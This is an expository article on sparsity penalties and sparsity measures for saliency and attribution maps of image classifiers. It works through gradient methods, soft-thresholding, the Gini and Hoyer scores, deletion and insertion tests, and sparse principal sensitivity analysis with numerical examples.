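# Sparsity constraints in saliency and attribution maps for image classifiers

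## What is a saliency map, and what makes one sparse?

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "sheep", "cow" or "goldfish". A saliency map is an array of the same size as the image that scores each pixel by how much it matters to one of those outputs. Software usually shows it as a heat map laid over the image. Developers use saliency maps to find which part of an image led to a wrong answer, or to check whether a correct answer was based on the relevant part. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a photograph of sheep in which a widely used network also reported a cow. The saliency map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep.

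For most deep networks, the raw saliency map is hard to read because small values are scattered across the whole image. Researchers have therefore borrowed penalties and constraints from statistics and signal processing that push most of a map's entries to zero. A map is sparse if most of its values are zero or close to it, and dense if most are not. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) describes the general aim as finding the simplest solution, with most entries zero or negligible, that still represents the underlying phenomenon faithfully. Getting zeros in a saliency map is easy, but keeping the map faithful is harder.

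### The gradient map and its variants

Write x for the image, laid out as one long list of pixel values, and S(x) for the score of the class under examination. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the construction from which most later work starts. They began with a classifier simple enough to read directly:

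S(x) = w·x + b

Each pixel has one weight in w, and a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters more than a pixel with a small one. A deep network's score is far from linear in the pixels. Close to one particular image x₀, though, a linear function approximates it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

w = ∂S/∂x at the point x₀

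Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of derivatives also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. The result is the simple gradient map.

This definition doesn't specify which output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the probability computed from it, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) used the probability in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. Two papers can therefore both report "the simple gradient" of the same network on the same image and show different arrays.

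A derivative is also a strictly local quantity, and this causes trouble when the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the most common switching element in image networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, so x clearly made the difference. But f is flat beyond x = 1, and at x = 2 the gradient is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline image x′ (usually a black one) to the actual image:

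IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the formula gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the entries sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the result is an attribution map, and one can read each score as that pixel's contribution to the output.

Two other variants appear often in the literature. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages their gradient maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies barely changed the result. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer, near the output, which produces a stack of small feature maps. It averages the gradient over each feature map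 to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. For VGG and AlexNet, this gives a heat map of only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image.

### Why raw gradient maps look dense and noisy

Density and noise are separate problems in a saliency map. A map is dense when few of its entries are zero, and noisy when neighbouring pixels get erratically different values. Gradient maps of deep networks are dense because the derivative for each pixel is a sum over an enormous number of active paths from that pixel to the output, each contributing the product of the weights along it, and ordinary training does nothing to make that sum exactly zero. SmoothGrad reduces noise but does little about density, because it averages maps, and an average of 50 non-zero numbers is rarely zero.

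Smilkov and colleagues listed several possible explanations for the noise. The map might be accurate, and pixels scattered across the image might really be central to the decision. The gradient might be a poor measure of importance because of flat regions like the one in the example above. Or the derivatives might fluctuate so sharply over tiny distances that the value at any single point is nearly meaningless. They had some direct evidence for this last explanation. They moved one image along a short line towards a slightly noisy copy that no human could tell apart from the original. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

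*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that irrelevant features pass through the ReLU units and leave traces in the map. The paper's method, Rectified Gradient, applies a threshold at every layer during the backward pass.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account so far of why gradient maps are grainy, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measure a map's graininess by its expected frequency, an average over the map's spatial frequencies that gives more weight to fine detail. They argue that fine grain in the gradient reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes. To test this, they trained networks that were identical except for the ReLU, which they replaced with versions smoothed to different degrees. On four image datasets, with ten random starts each, graininess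 rose on average as the smoothed unit approached the true ReLU. A good part of the grain therefore comes from the network itself rather than from how the map is drawn. On this view, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM explain a smoothed substitute for the network, and they call the resulting discrepancy the "explanation gap".

The grainy noise in a saliency map does not necessarily matter to the decision. Adding the ripple 0.001 × sin(1000t) to a score changes the score by at most 0.001, far too little to change most answers, but changes its slope by as much as 1. A network's derivative can therefore vary sharply while its output barely changes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. This question is central to sparsity constraints because they delete small, scattered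 values, which is harmless only if those values carried no information about the decision.

Judging sparsity by eye is also unsafe, because the way a map is computed and displayed can make it look misleadingly sparse. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless one caps the values at about the 99th percentile, the heat map can come out almost entirely black, even though hardly any entry is zero. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which creates misleading zeros. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up, however much the classifier depends on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel.

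### Four quantities to penalise

The most literal measure of sparsity is the L0 count, the number of non-zero entries in a map. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The group norm, also written L2,1, is calculated by dividing the map into blocks, such as square patches of pixels, and adding up the Euclidean length of each block (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels.

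Three maps of 4 by 4 pixels can each have entries that sum to 4 but are arranged differently. The first map has four ones in its top left 2 by 2 quarter. The second has a one in the top left pixel of each quarter. The third has 0.25 in every pixel.

| | Corner block | Scattered | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 count | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| L1 norm | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Group norm, 2 by 2 blocks | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total variation | 4 | 12 | 0 |

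The L0 count shows that the even map is dense, but it does not distinguish a compact region from scattered dots. The group norm and total variation do, so researchers who want connected regions add one or the other. Total variation is lowest for the even map, which has no zeros, so penalizing it alone produces smooth maps rather than sparse ones.

The row for the L1 norm may come as a surprise, since this is the quantity that people most often penalise to get sparse maps, and it is the same for all three. The L1 norm measures total size. It produces zeros only when it competes with some other requirement, typically that the map stay close to the original gradient or that the classifier keep its answer. That competition has the general form

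minimise (misfit) + λ × (penalty)

where the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. One can instead minimise the misfit under a hard limit on the penalty. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, explain that for convex problems, those without misleading local minima, the two versions trace out the same family of solutions as λ or the limit varies. There is no simple conversion between a value of λ and a value of the limit, however, and λ tends to be easier to tune. The equivalence rests on convexity. A deep network's score is not a convex function of its input, so once the misfit involves running the classifier again, the choice between a penalty and a limit can change the result.

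### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

The mechanism is visible with a single pixel. Let g be its value in the original gradient map and z its value in the new one. The task is to choose z so as to minimise

½(z − g)² + λ|z|

If the best z is positive, then |z| = z and the derivative of the whole expression is z − g + λ. Setting this to zero gives z = g − λ, which is positive only if g > λ. By the same argument, a negative solution is z = g + λ, which requires g < −λ. If g lies between −λ and λ, neither case applies. The slope of the expression is then λ − g ≥ 0 just to the right of zero and −λ − g ≤ 0 just to the left, so the expression does not fall in either direction and its minimum is at exactly z = 0.

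This rule, called soft-thresholding, shrinks every entry towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in absolute value to zero. If the L1 penalty is replaced with a squared one, ½λz², the derivative becomes z − g + λz and the solution is z = g/(1 + λ), which is zero only if g is zero. This is because the squared penalty's slope, λz, shrinks along with z, while the L1 penalty's slope has magnitude λ however small z becomes, so it keeps pushing equally hard until the entry reaches zero.

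For a five-pixel map (3, −1.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty gives (2.5, −1, 0, 0, 0). The squared penalty gives roughly (2, −1, 0.27, −0.13, 0.07), which is fainter but still dense. The L1 penalty also shrinks the two remaining entries by 0.5 each, so their sizes no longer match the gradient. An L0 penalty, which adds λ for each non-zero entry, avoids this. It leaves an entry g unchanged if ½g² exceeds λ and sets it to zero otherwise, giving (3, −1.5, 0, 0, 0).

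The L0 count is practical in this toy problem because we can decide about each pixel separately. When pixels act together through a classifier, the value of keeping one depends on which others remain, so we have to search over subsets of pixels. Four pixels have 16 subsets, but a photograph has more than any computer could list. Bach and colleagues describe such problems as hard combinatorial ones, with the L1 norm as the traditional convex substitute. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, add that because the L0 count treats an infinitesimal value like a large one, its derivative gives an optimiser no direction and a trace of noise ruins it as a measure. Counting only the entries above a threshold helps with the noise, but the result then depends on the threshold.

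*Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) describes how soft-thresholding applies to blocks. With the group norm as penalty, a block whose Euclidean length is at most λ becomes zero, and any other block keeps its direction while its length shrinks by λ. With λ = 1, the block (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes zero, while (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2). The block (3, 0.1) becomes about (2.0, 0.07). Its second entry stays nonzero because the first is large, whereas an L1 penalty would have set it to zero. Bach and colleagues note that the group norm removes whole groups but does not promote sparsity inside them. Gong and colleagues use it for that reason, with patches of pixels as the groups, to get maps that highlight connected areas.

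### Two scores for how sparse a map is

A penalty produces sparsity, but comparing the sparsity of finished maps requires a measure that doesn't depend on their overall scale. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes every gradient, and therefore the L1 norm, ten times larger. Two measures that are unaffected by scale are common in work on saliency maps.

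The Gini index comes from the study of unequal wealth. Take the absolute values of the N entries and sort them from the smallest, c₍₁₎, to the largest, c₍N₎. Hurley and Rickard define it as

Gini = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / L1 norm) × (N − k + ½)/N

For the four-pixel map (4, 0, 0, 0), only the last term of the sum is non-zero. It equals 4/4 × ½/4 = 0.125, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each entry is a quarter of the total and the fractions in the last bracket add up to 2, so the index is 1 − 2 × ¼ × 2 = 0. A map with a single non-zero entry among N has an index of 1 − 1/N, so a four-pixel map can reach at most 0.75, while the map of a full-sized photograph can come very close to 1.

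Hoyer sparseness compares the L1 norm with the Euclidean length, or L2 norm, of the entire map. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced it for a method that breaks images up into parts:

Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

For (4, 0, 0, 0), the L1 and L2 norms are both 4, so their ratio is 1 and Hoyer's measure is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the L1 norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 2, so their ratio is 2 and the measure is (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. The measure is 1 only when a single entry is non-zero and 0 only when all entries have the same absolute value.

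Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, most of them from the economics of inequality. For example, sparsity should fall when some of a large entry's value moves to a small one, and it should rise when zeros are added. Only the Gini index met all six. Hoyer sparseness fails on cloning, the requirement that a map and two copies of it side by side should score the same. Cloning (4, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) leaves the Gini index at 0.75 but lowers Hoyer sparseness from 1 to about 0.77. This can matter in practice because enlarging a coarse map by repeating its cells is a form of cloning. Gong and colleagues report the Gini index, while Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, use Hoyer sparseness and a thresholded count, so their figures are not directly comparable.

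Neither score depends on where the large values are. The corner block and the scattered dots from the table above both have a Gini index of 0.75 and a Hoyer sparseness of about 0.67, although a viewer would find one much easier to interpret than the other.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map ranks pixels correctly. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map scores highest, and plots the classifier's probability for the class against the share of pixels removed. With a good map, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty canvas in the same order, and a large area is good.

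Suppose an image has four pixels, A to D, where A and B are like a cat's two eyes. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if A or B is present and 0.1 if neither is. C and D don't affect the output. One map ranks the pixels A, B, C, D. Another map is very sparse. It gives A a positive score and the other three pixels zero, and an arbitrary tie-break ranks those three C, D, B.

| Pixels removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
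|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, order A, C, D, B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Insertion, either order | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

Both maps get the best possible score on insertion, but the sparse map gets the worst possible score on deletion. It leaves out one eye, which remains after deletion and is enough for the classifier to give the same answer.

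Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels by score, which causes a problem specific to sparse maps. Soft-thresholding a map of absolute values does not change the ranking of the surviving pixels, so the curve stays the same until they run out. The remaining pixels all score zero, so the rest of the curve depends on how the software breaks ties.

The choice of replacement for missing pixels also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted regions with a constant value, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch of pixels revealed on a plain canvas might be classified as a balloon whatever it contains. A year earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues had objected more broadly that the score may drop simply because the network was never trained on such altered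 images, in which case the test reveals little about the map.

The two tests can also disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion begins far from it. In its comparison of grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, finer grids, which give sharper maps, improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. A method's rank can therefore depend on which test its developers emphasize.

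### What exactly becomes sparse

"Sparse saliency map" can refer to the result of three different operations, and a zero means something different in each. The simplest operation changes only the map, not the classifier, for instance by soft-thresholding the gradient. A zero in the resulting map means only that the derivative was small. For one image shown by Gong and colleagues, such processing made the map sparser but reduced its fidelity, measured by a pixel-removal score, by more than 82% relative to the simple gradient.

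One can also make the visible part of the image sparse. A mask is an array m of values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep when the classifier gets the image again, with some filler b, such as grey or blur, in place of the rest:

x̃ = m × x + (1 − m) × b

An optimiser then looks for a mask that keeps the class score S(x̃) high while the L1 norm of m stays low. A zero now means that the classifier could do without the pixel, given everything the mask kept. In the cat example the smallest sufficient mask keeps A and drops B, although B would have served equally well. (Masks do not have to lead to sparse maps. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, tries many random masks and averages them, with the classifier's output as the weight, and the result is smooth.)

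The remaining option is to train the classifier so that its own gradients are sparse. A zero in the simple gradient map then means that, to first order, a small change to that pixel does not change the score. Gong and colleagues penalise the gradients indirectly through adversarial training, which uses images altered, within a set limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. Lunk and colleagues explain theoretically, for two-layer networks, why this training yields sparse gradients while ordinary training yields noisy ones. The map is the unprocessed gradient, but it describes a different classifier, so it is of little use to someone who needs to understand the one already in service.

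In all three cases, sparsity is a property of an array of numbers and can be computed without running a classifier. Faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier used, depends on both the map and the classifier. A procedure that marks only the top left pixel of every image gets a perfect Hoyer score but explains nothing about the classifier's decisions. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) therefore reports sparseness and faithfulness separately, and cautions that no single metric is neutral between families of methods.

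Usefulness to people is a separate property, and it depends on who is looking at the map and what they need to decide. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful map would mark the road. Comparing the map with a human-drawn box around the car would count this as an error, but a developer looking for that flaw needs to see the marked road. By contrast, an unprocessed gradient map is an exact record of the classifier's derivatives at that image, but most people can understand little of it.

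## Can a few sparse maps show what a classifier has learned about a class?

A gradient map describes a classifier's response to one image. To find out what the classifier has learned about a whole class, such as nines or sheep, someone would have to look through thousands of these maps for a common pattern. Brain-imaging researchers met this problem early, because they wanted to know which brain regions distinguish one mental task from another, and a single scan could not show this. They summarised the gradients from a whole dataset in one map. A group in Kyoto later extended this to a small set of maps, which can also be sparse.

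### One map for many images

In 1994 Zurada and colleagues developed sensitivity analysis to find inputs that a neural network could do without. Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, turned it into a general way of drawing brain maps from classifiers. Their sensitivity map scores each location by its average squared derivative:

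sᵢ = average over images of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Here f is the classifier's output for one class, which Kjems and colleagues took to be the logarithm of the class probability.

Squaring the derivatives before averaging them prevents them from cancelling out. If a pixel raises the score in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, its average derivative is zero even though it always matters. An experiment in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, by Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Six volunteers in a scanner saw a checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. The classifier had to tell one-sided displays from the other two conditions. More activity in the right visual cortex is evidence for a one-sided display if the left visual cortex is quiet, but evidence against it if the left is active,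 so the derivatives change sign from scan to scan.

The researchers split six volunteers into two groups of three in all ten possible ways, trained a classifier on each group, and correlated the resulting maps. The squared maps correlated at 0.78 for one class and 0.76 for the other, but the signed maps, which average the plain derivatives, correlated at only 0.36. Clustering the scans by gradient similarity and averaging within each cluster raised the correlations for the signed maps to between 0.53 and 0.61.

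### From single pixels to directions

Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, kept the signs in another way. Instead of measuring the response to each pixel separately, they considered changes to many pixels at once. Call such a change a direction v: an image-sized list that might brighten one pixel, darken a second and leave a third alone. If r(x) is the gradient of f at image x, then f changes along v at the rate v·r(x). Squaring this rate and averaging over the images gives the sensitivity in that direction:

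s(v) = average of (v·r(x))² = vᵀKv

K is a square matrix with one row and one column per pixel, and its entries are

Kᵢⱼ = average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ)

The diagonal of K is the older sensitivity map. The other entries show whether the derivatives of two pixels tend to have the same or opposite signs.

The next step is to find the direction of greatest sensitivity. Doubling v would quadruple s(v), so the comparison has to be between directions of the same length, and the problem is to maximise vᵀKv subject to vᵀv = 1. At the maximum, the derivative of vᵀKv − μ(vᵀv − 1) must be zero for some number μ, which gives

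Kv = μv

The candidates are therefore the eigenvectors of K, the directions that K stretches without turning. The sensitivity along an eigenvector v is its eigenvalue, μ = vᵀKv, so the most sensitive direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Koyamada and colleagues call it the principal sensitivity map. The second map is the most sensitive direction at right angles to the first, the third is the most sensitive at right angles to both, and so on.

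Principal Sensitivity Analysis (PSA) is principal component analysis (PCA) of uncentred gradients. PCA finds the directions in which a dataset varies most by computing the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. K has the same form as that matrix, with gradients in place of data points, but PSA does not subtract the average gradient. Leaving out this step is sensible because a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so subtracting the average would leave nothing to analyse.

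The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the older sensitivity map, so one can calculate what share of the total sensitivity the first few maps cover. *TrIM* (2024) explains that if a function depends on its input through only s directions, K, which statisticians call the expected gradient outer product, has at most s non-zero eigenvalues. The first s maps then cover all of the sensitivity. Even a complete set of maps, however, describes only how the output responds to the input, not how the network computes it. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that networks that compute the same function have exactly the same K, even if their internal representations differ.

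### What the signs add

Suppose a classifier of three-pixel images has the gradient (2, −2, 0.2) at every image. The older sensitivity map squares each entry and gives (4, 4, 0.04). The matrix K has one non-zero eigenvalue, 8.04, and the principal map is the gradient scaled to length 1, about (0.71, −0.71, 0.07). Both maps give the first two pixels equal magnitude, but only the principal map shows that they have opposite effects, so brightening both equally does almost nothing. The older map looks sparser because squaring shrinks the third pixel's value from a tenth of the others' magnitude to a hundredth.

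Only the relative signs in a map are meaningful, because v and −v have the same sensitivity. The principal map shows that the first two pixels have opposite effects on the score, but not which one raises it. This ambiguity also prevents cancellation, because the product of two derivatives stays the same when both change sign.

A simplified version of the checkerboard task shows the limits of this protection. The gradient for the left and right visual cortex is (1, −1) in half of the one-sided scans and (−1, 1) in the other half. The plain average is (0, 0), but the principal map is (0.71, −0.71), which correctly gives the two regions opposite signs. When the scans with no checkerboard or two are added, with gradients of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), K becomes the identity matrix. The classifier is then equally sensitive in every direction, and the principal map no longer singles out the contrast between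 the regions. The map therefore depends on which images are averaged as well as on the classifier.

Koyamada and colleagues averaged over all test images, whatever their class, and took f to be the logarithm of the class probability. When the network confidently classifies an image as a nine, the probability of "9" is close to its maximum of 1 and its logarithm is nearly flat, so the image contributes almost nothing to K. Most of the map labelled "9" therefore comes from images of other digits, and shows which changes to them would raise or lower the network's probability for "9".

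### Sparse PSA, term by term

Principal maps are dense, for the same reason that individual gradient maps are. To make them sparse, Koyamada and colleagues replaced the eigenvector problem with one of reconstruction:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖r(xᵢ) − Vαᵢ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖₁, subject to ‖αᵢ‖ = 1

The first sum runs over the N images, and r(xᵢ) is the gradient at image i. The columns of V are the p shared maps v₁ to vₚ. Each image has its own list of p weights, αᵢ, and Vαᵢ is the weighted sum of the maps that approximates the image's gradient. The first sum therefore measures the error of these approximations. The second sum is the penalty, which is the L1 norm of the maps multiplied by λ. Without the condition on αᵢ, one could shrink the penalty without changing the fit by scaling the maps down and the weights up.

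In the three-pixel example with p = 1, the condition leaves only the weights 1 and −1, and the weight can be 1 for every image. All images then contribute the same misfit. Dividing the whole expression by N leaves

½‖(2, −2, 0.2) − v‖² + (λ/N)‖v‖₁

which is the soft-thresholding problem with threshold λ/N. For λ/N = 0.5 the solution is (1.5, −1.5, 0), or (0.71, −0.71, 0) after scaling to length 1. The small third entry has disappeared and the opposition between the other two remains.

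The formula comes from sparse PCA, specifically from one of two approaches to PCA that Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009) distinguish in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*. The first is to find directions that capture the most variance, usually one at a time, removing each from the data before looking for the next. The second is to find a dictionary, a set of building blocks that reconstructs the data with little error. Both approaches give the same components for ordinary PCA, but they become different problems when sparsity is required. Plain PSA uses the first approach and sparse PSA uses the second.

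Sparse coding is closely related to sparse PSA, but it penalises the weights instead of the maps. Each image therefore uses only a few building blocks, which may themselves be dense, whereas in sparse PSA each image's gradient may draw on all p sparse maps. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) penalises both for faces and patches of photographs, with about ten non-zero weights per image. Other researchers apply sparse coding to a network's internal features.

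### Finding the maps

No formula gives the best maps and the best weights together. Jenatton and colleagues explain that problems of this type are convex in either the maps or the weights when the other is fixed, but not in both jointly. The usual algorithm alternates between updating the maps and updating the weights, and no step increases the objective.

Koyamada and colleagues used the sparse PCA routine in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. In version 0.18 of the library, the code (Niculae, Varoquaux and Gramfort, *sparse_pca.py*) swaps the rows and columns of the gradient table, so that each pixel becomes a data point, and passes the result to a sparse-coding routine. The sparse codes it returns are the maps.

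With a single map, the algorithm gives each image a weight proportional to the overlap of its gradient with the current map, r(xᵢ)·v, and scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. It then soft-thresholds the weighted sum of the gradients by λ to get the new map. Suppose there are two images, with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 0.5. From the starting map (0.1, 1), the algorithm reaches (2.5, 0) after a few rounds. From (0.05, 1), it reaches (0, 0.5). In the first round of the second run, the first pixel's weighted sum is about 0.44, which is below the threshold, so the pixel is set to zero. The first image then gets zero weight, so the pixel stays at zero in every later round.

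The objective is 1.9 at the first of these solutions and 4.9 at the second, so the second is worse, but the algorithm cannot leave it. For the same gradients, plain PSA finds the leading map (1, 0) from either starting point. In practice one would run sparse PSA from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest objective.

### What the penalty costs

Principal maps are at right angles to one another, but sparse maps usually are not, so adding their sensitivities can count the overlap twice. For example, let K have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the total sensitivity is 5. The maps (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have sensitivities of 4 and 2.5, which add up to 6.5. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019), in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*, warn that the usual PCA calculations of explained variance and residuals do not carry over to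 sparse PCA for this reason.

Overlap also makes the maps harder to interpret. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (2014) notes that very sparse orthogonal components usually share no variables, so each would have its own pixels and its own meaning. It also criticises many sparse PCA algorithms for leaving the leading components dense and making only the minor ones sparse. The average sparsity then looks good even though the sparse components explain very little. For sparse PSA, it is sensible to report the number of zeros and the sensitivity of each map separately.

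There is also no principled way to choose λ, and even its scale is uncertain. The published formula fixes the length of each image's list of weights, while the formula in scikit-learn's user guide, *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, fixes the length of each component's weights across all images. In the three-pixel example, this changes the threshold from λ/N to λ/√N. With 10,000 images and λ = 5, the threshold is 0.0005 under the published formula and 0.05 under the library's. Someone who programmed the formula as printed and copied the published value of λ would apply a penalty 100 times weaker than the library's.

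In scikit-learn 1.7.2, the sparse PCA routine (*_sparse_pca.py*) also subtracts the mean gradient before it starts, which the version 0.18 code did not do. If every image had the same three-pixel gradient, (2, −2, 0.2), the newer routine would return a blank map. For real networks the effect is less drastic, but the map shows how the gradient varies between images rather than what the gradients have in common.

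### The digit experiments

Koyamada and colleagues tried PSA on two sets of 28 by 28 pixel digits. They made the first set from ten fixed templates, one per digit, so every 3 has the same position and shape. To make each image, they flipped each pixel of a template with probability 0.2, added random noise to the intensities and set negative values to zero. The second set was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each set had 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

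| | Synthetic digits | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one, 500 units | two, 500 units each |
| Test error | 0.36% | 1.37% |
| Sparse maps per digit (p) | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty (λ) | 5 | 40 |

On the synthetic digits, both the older sensitivity maps and the first principal maps marked the margins of the image as unimportant. The principal maps also gave opposite signs to strokes that should be present and strokes that should be absent, which the older maps drew alike. The principal maps for 2, 4, 5 and 9 each showed an unbroken figure of the digit.

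The later maps also carried distinct information. When the researchers restricted the average to fours and nines, the output for "9" was more sensitive along its third map than along its first. The third map was most intense at the topmost edge, where a stroke closes the loop of a nine but is missing from an open four. For both networks, roughly the first ten of 784 possible maps dominated the sensitivity for distinguishing pairs of digits. This is the paper's best evidence that a few maps can summarise a classifier, though it concerns the dense maps. It also suggests that p = 3 is rather low for the sparse ones.

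Sparse PSA removed the faint pixels and concentrated the maps on a few strokes. Koyamada and colleagues judged the MNIST maps much clearer than the dense versions, but their only evidence was visual. They did not report how many values were zero, how well three sparse maps reconstructed the gradients, or whether removing the marked pixels changed the output. The maps' sparsity can't be inferred from the two values of λ either, because the size of the gradients differs between networks, and a λ of 40 on one may be no stricter than 5 on the other.

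### Why the images have to line up

The MNIST maps were less clear than the synthetic ones, which Koyamada and colleagues attributed to variation in the position and slant of handwritten digits. A given pixel may fall on a stroke in one image and on the background in the next, but a shared map depends on each pixel meaning the same thing in every image.

Misalignment can do worse than blur. Suppose that the classifier responds to an edge between a bright and a dark pixel, so that the gradient of a three-pixel image is (1, −1, 0), and that in half of the images the edge sits one pixel further right, giving (0, 1, −1). The first principal map of this mixture is about (0.41, −0.82, 0.41). It shows a thin dark line with bright pixels on both sides, a pattern that appears in none of the gradients. A sparsity penalty won't repair this, because it removes small entries and the false pattern has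 large ones. In photographs of sheep, where the animal can be anywhere and any size, a shared map of pixels would mean next to nothing. (Eigen-CAM, a later method that also uses principal components, avoids the issue by working on the feature maps of one image at a time.)

The remedy is registration, shifting and warping every image to fit a common template. Koyamada and colleagues saw no simple way to do this for digits, because each digit would need its own template and we don't know which digit an image shows until it has been classified.

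A shared map can be very informative when the objects line up. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, computed K for networks that classified photographs of faces. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, and the diagonal of its K, which is the older sensitivity map, was brightest on the eyes. To check the map, they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes, in the area that the map marked, lowered accuracy by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. Using a single mask for all photographs works only if the faces are in roughly the same place.

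The same paper tests a truly sparse shared map. The researchers took the diagonal of a matrix of first-layer weights, which correlated with K at 0.97 or more in four face-classification tasks, and kept only the top 2% of pixel values, 553 per photograph. New networks trained on these values alone were consistently more accurate in many tasks than networks trained on whole photographs. The selected pixels evidently held enough information for the task. This doesn't prove that the original network ignored the other 98%, because retraining produced a different classifier.

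### Registered brain scans

Brain scans suit shared maps better than handwriting does, because laboratories routinely align them to a standard brain. Koyamada, Shikauchi and colleagues (2015), in *Deep learning of fMRI big data*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 499 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. The participants performed seven kinds of task, including gambling, listening to stories and moving a finger or toe. The researchers averaged each scan within each of 116 anatomical regions, trained networks to recognise the task from a single scan, and tested them on people whose scans were not used in training.

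Their best network, with two hidden layers, was right 50.74% of the time. Always guessing the most common task would have scored 20.88%, and linear classifiers did no better than that. Plain PSA then gave three signed maps per task. In some, the researchers recognised known brain networks, such as the fronto-parietal network. The maps also varied little between the ten rounds of cross-validation, which trained the classifier on different groups of people.

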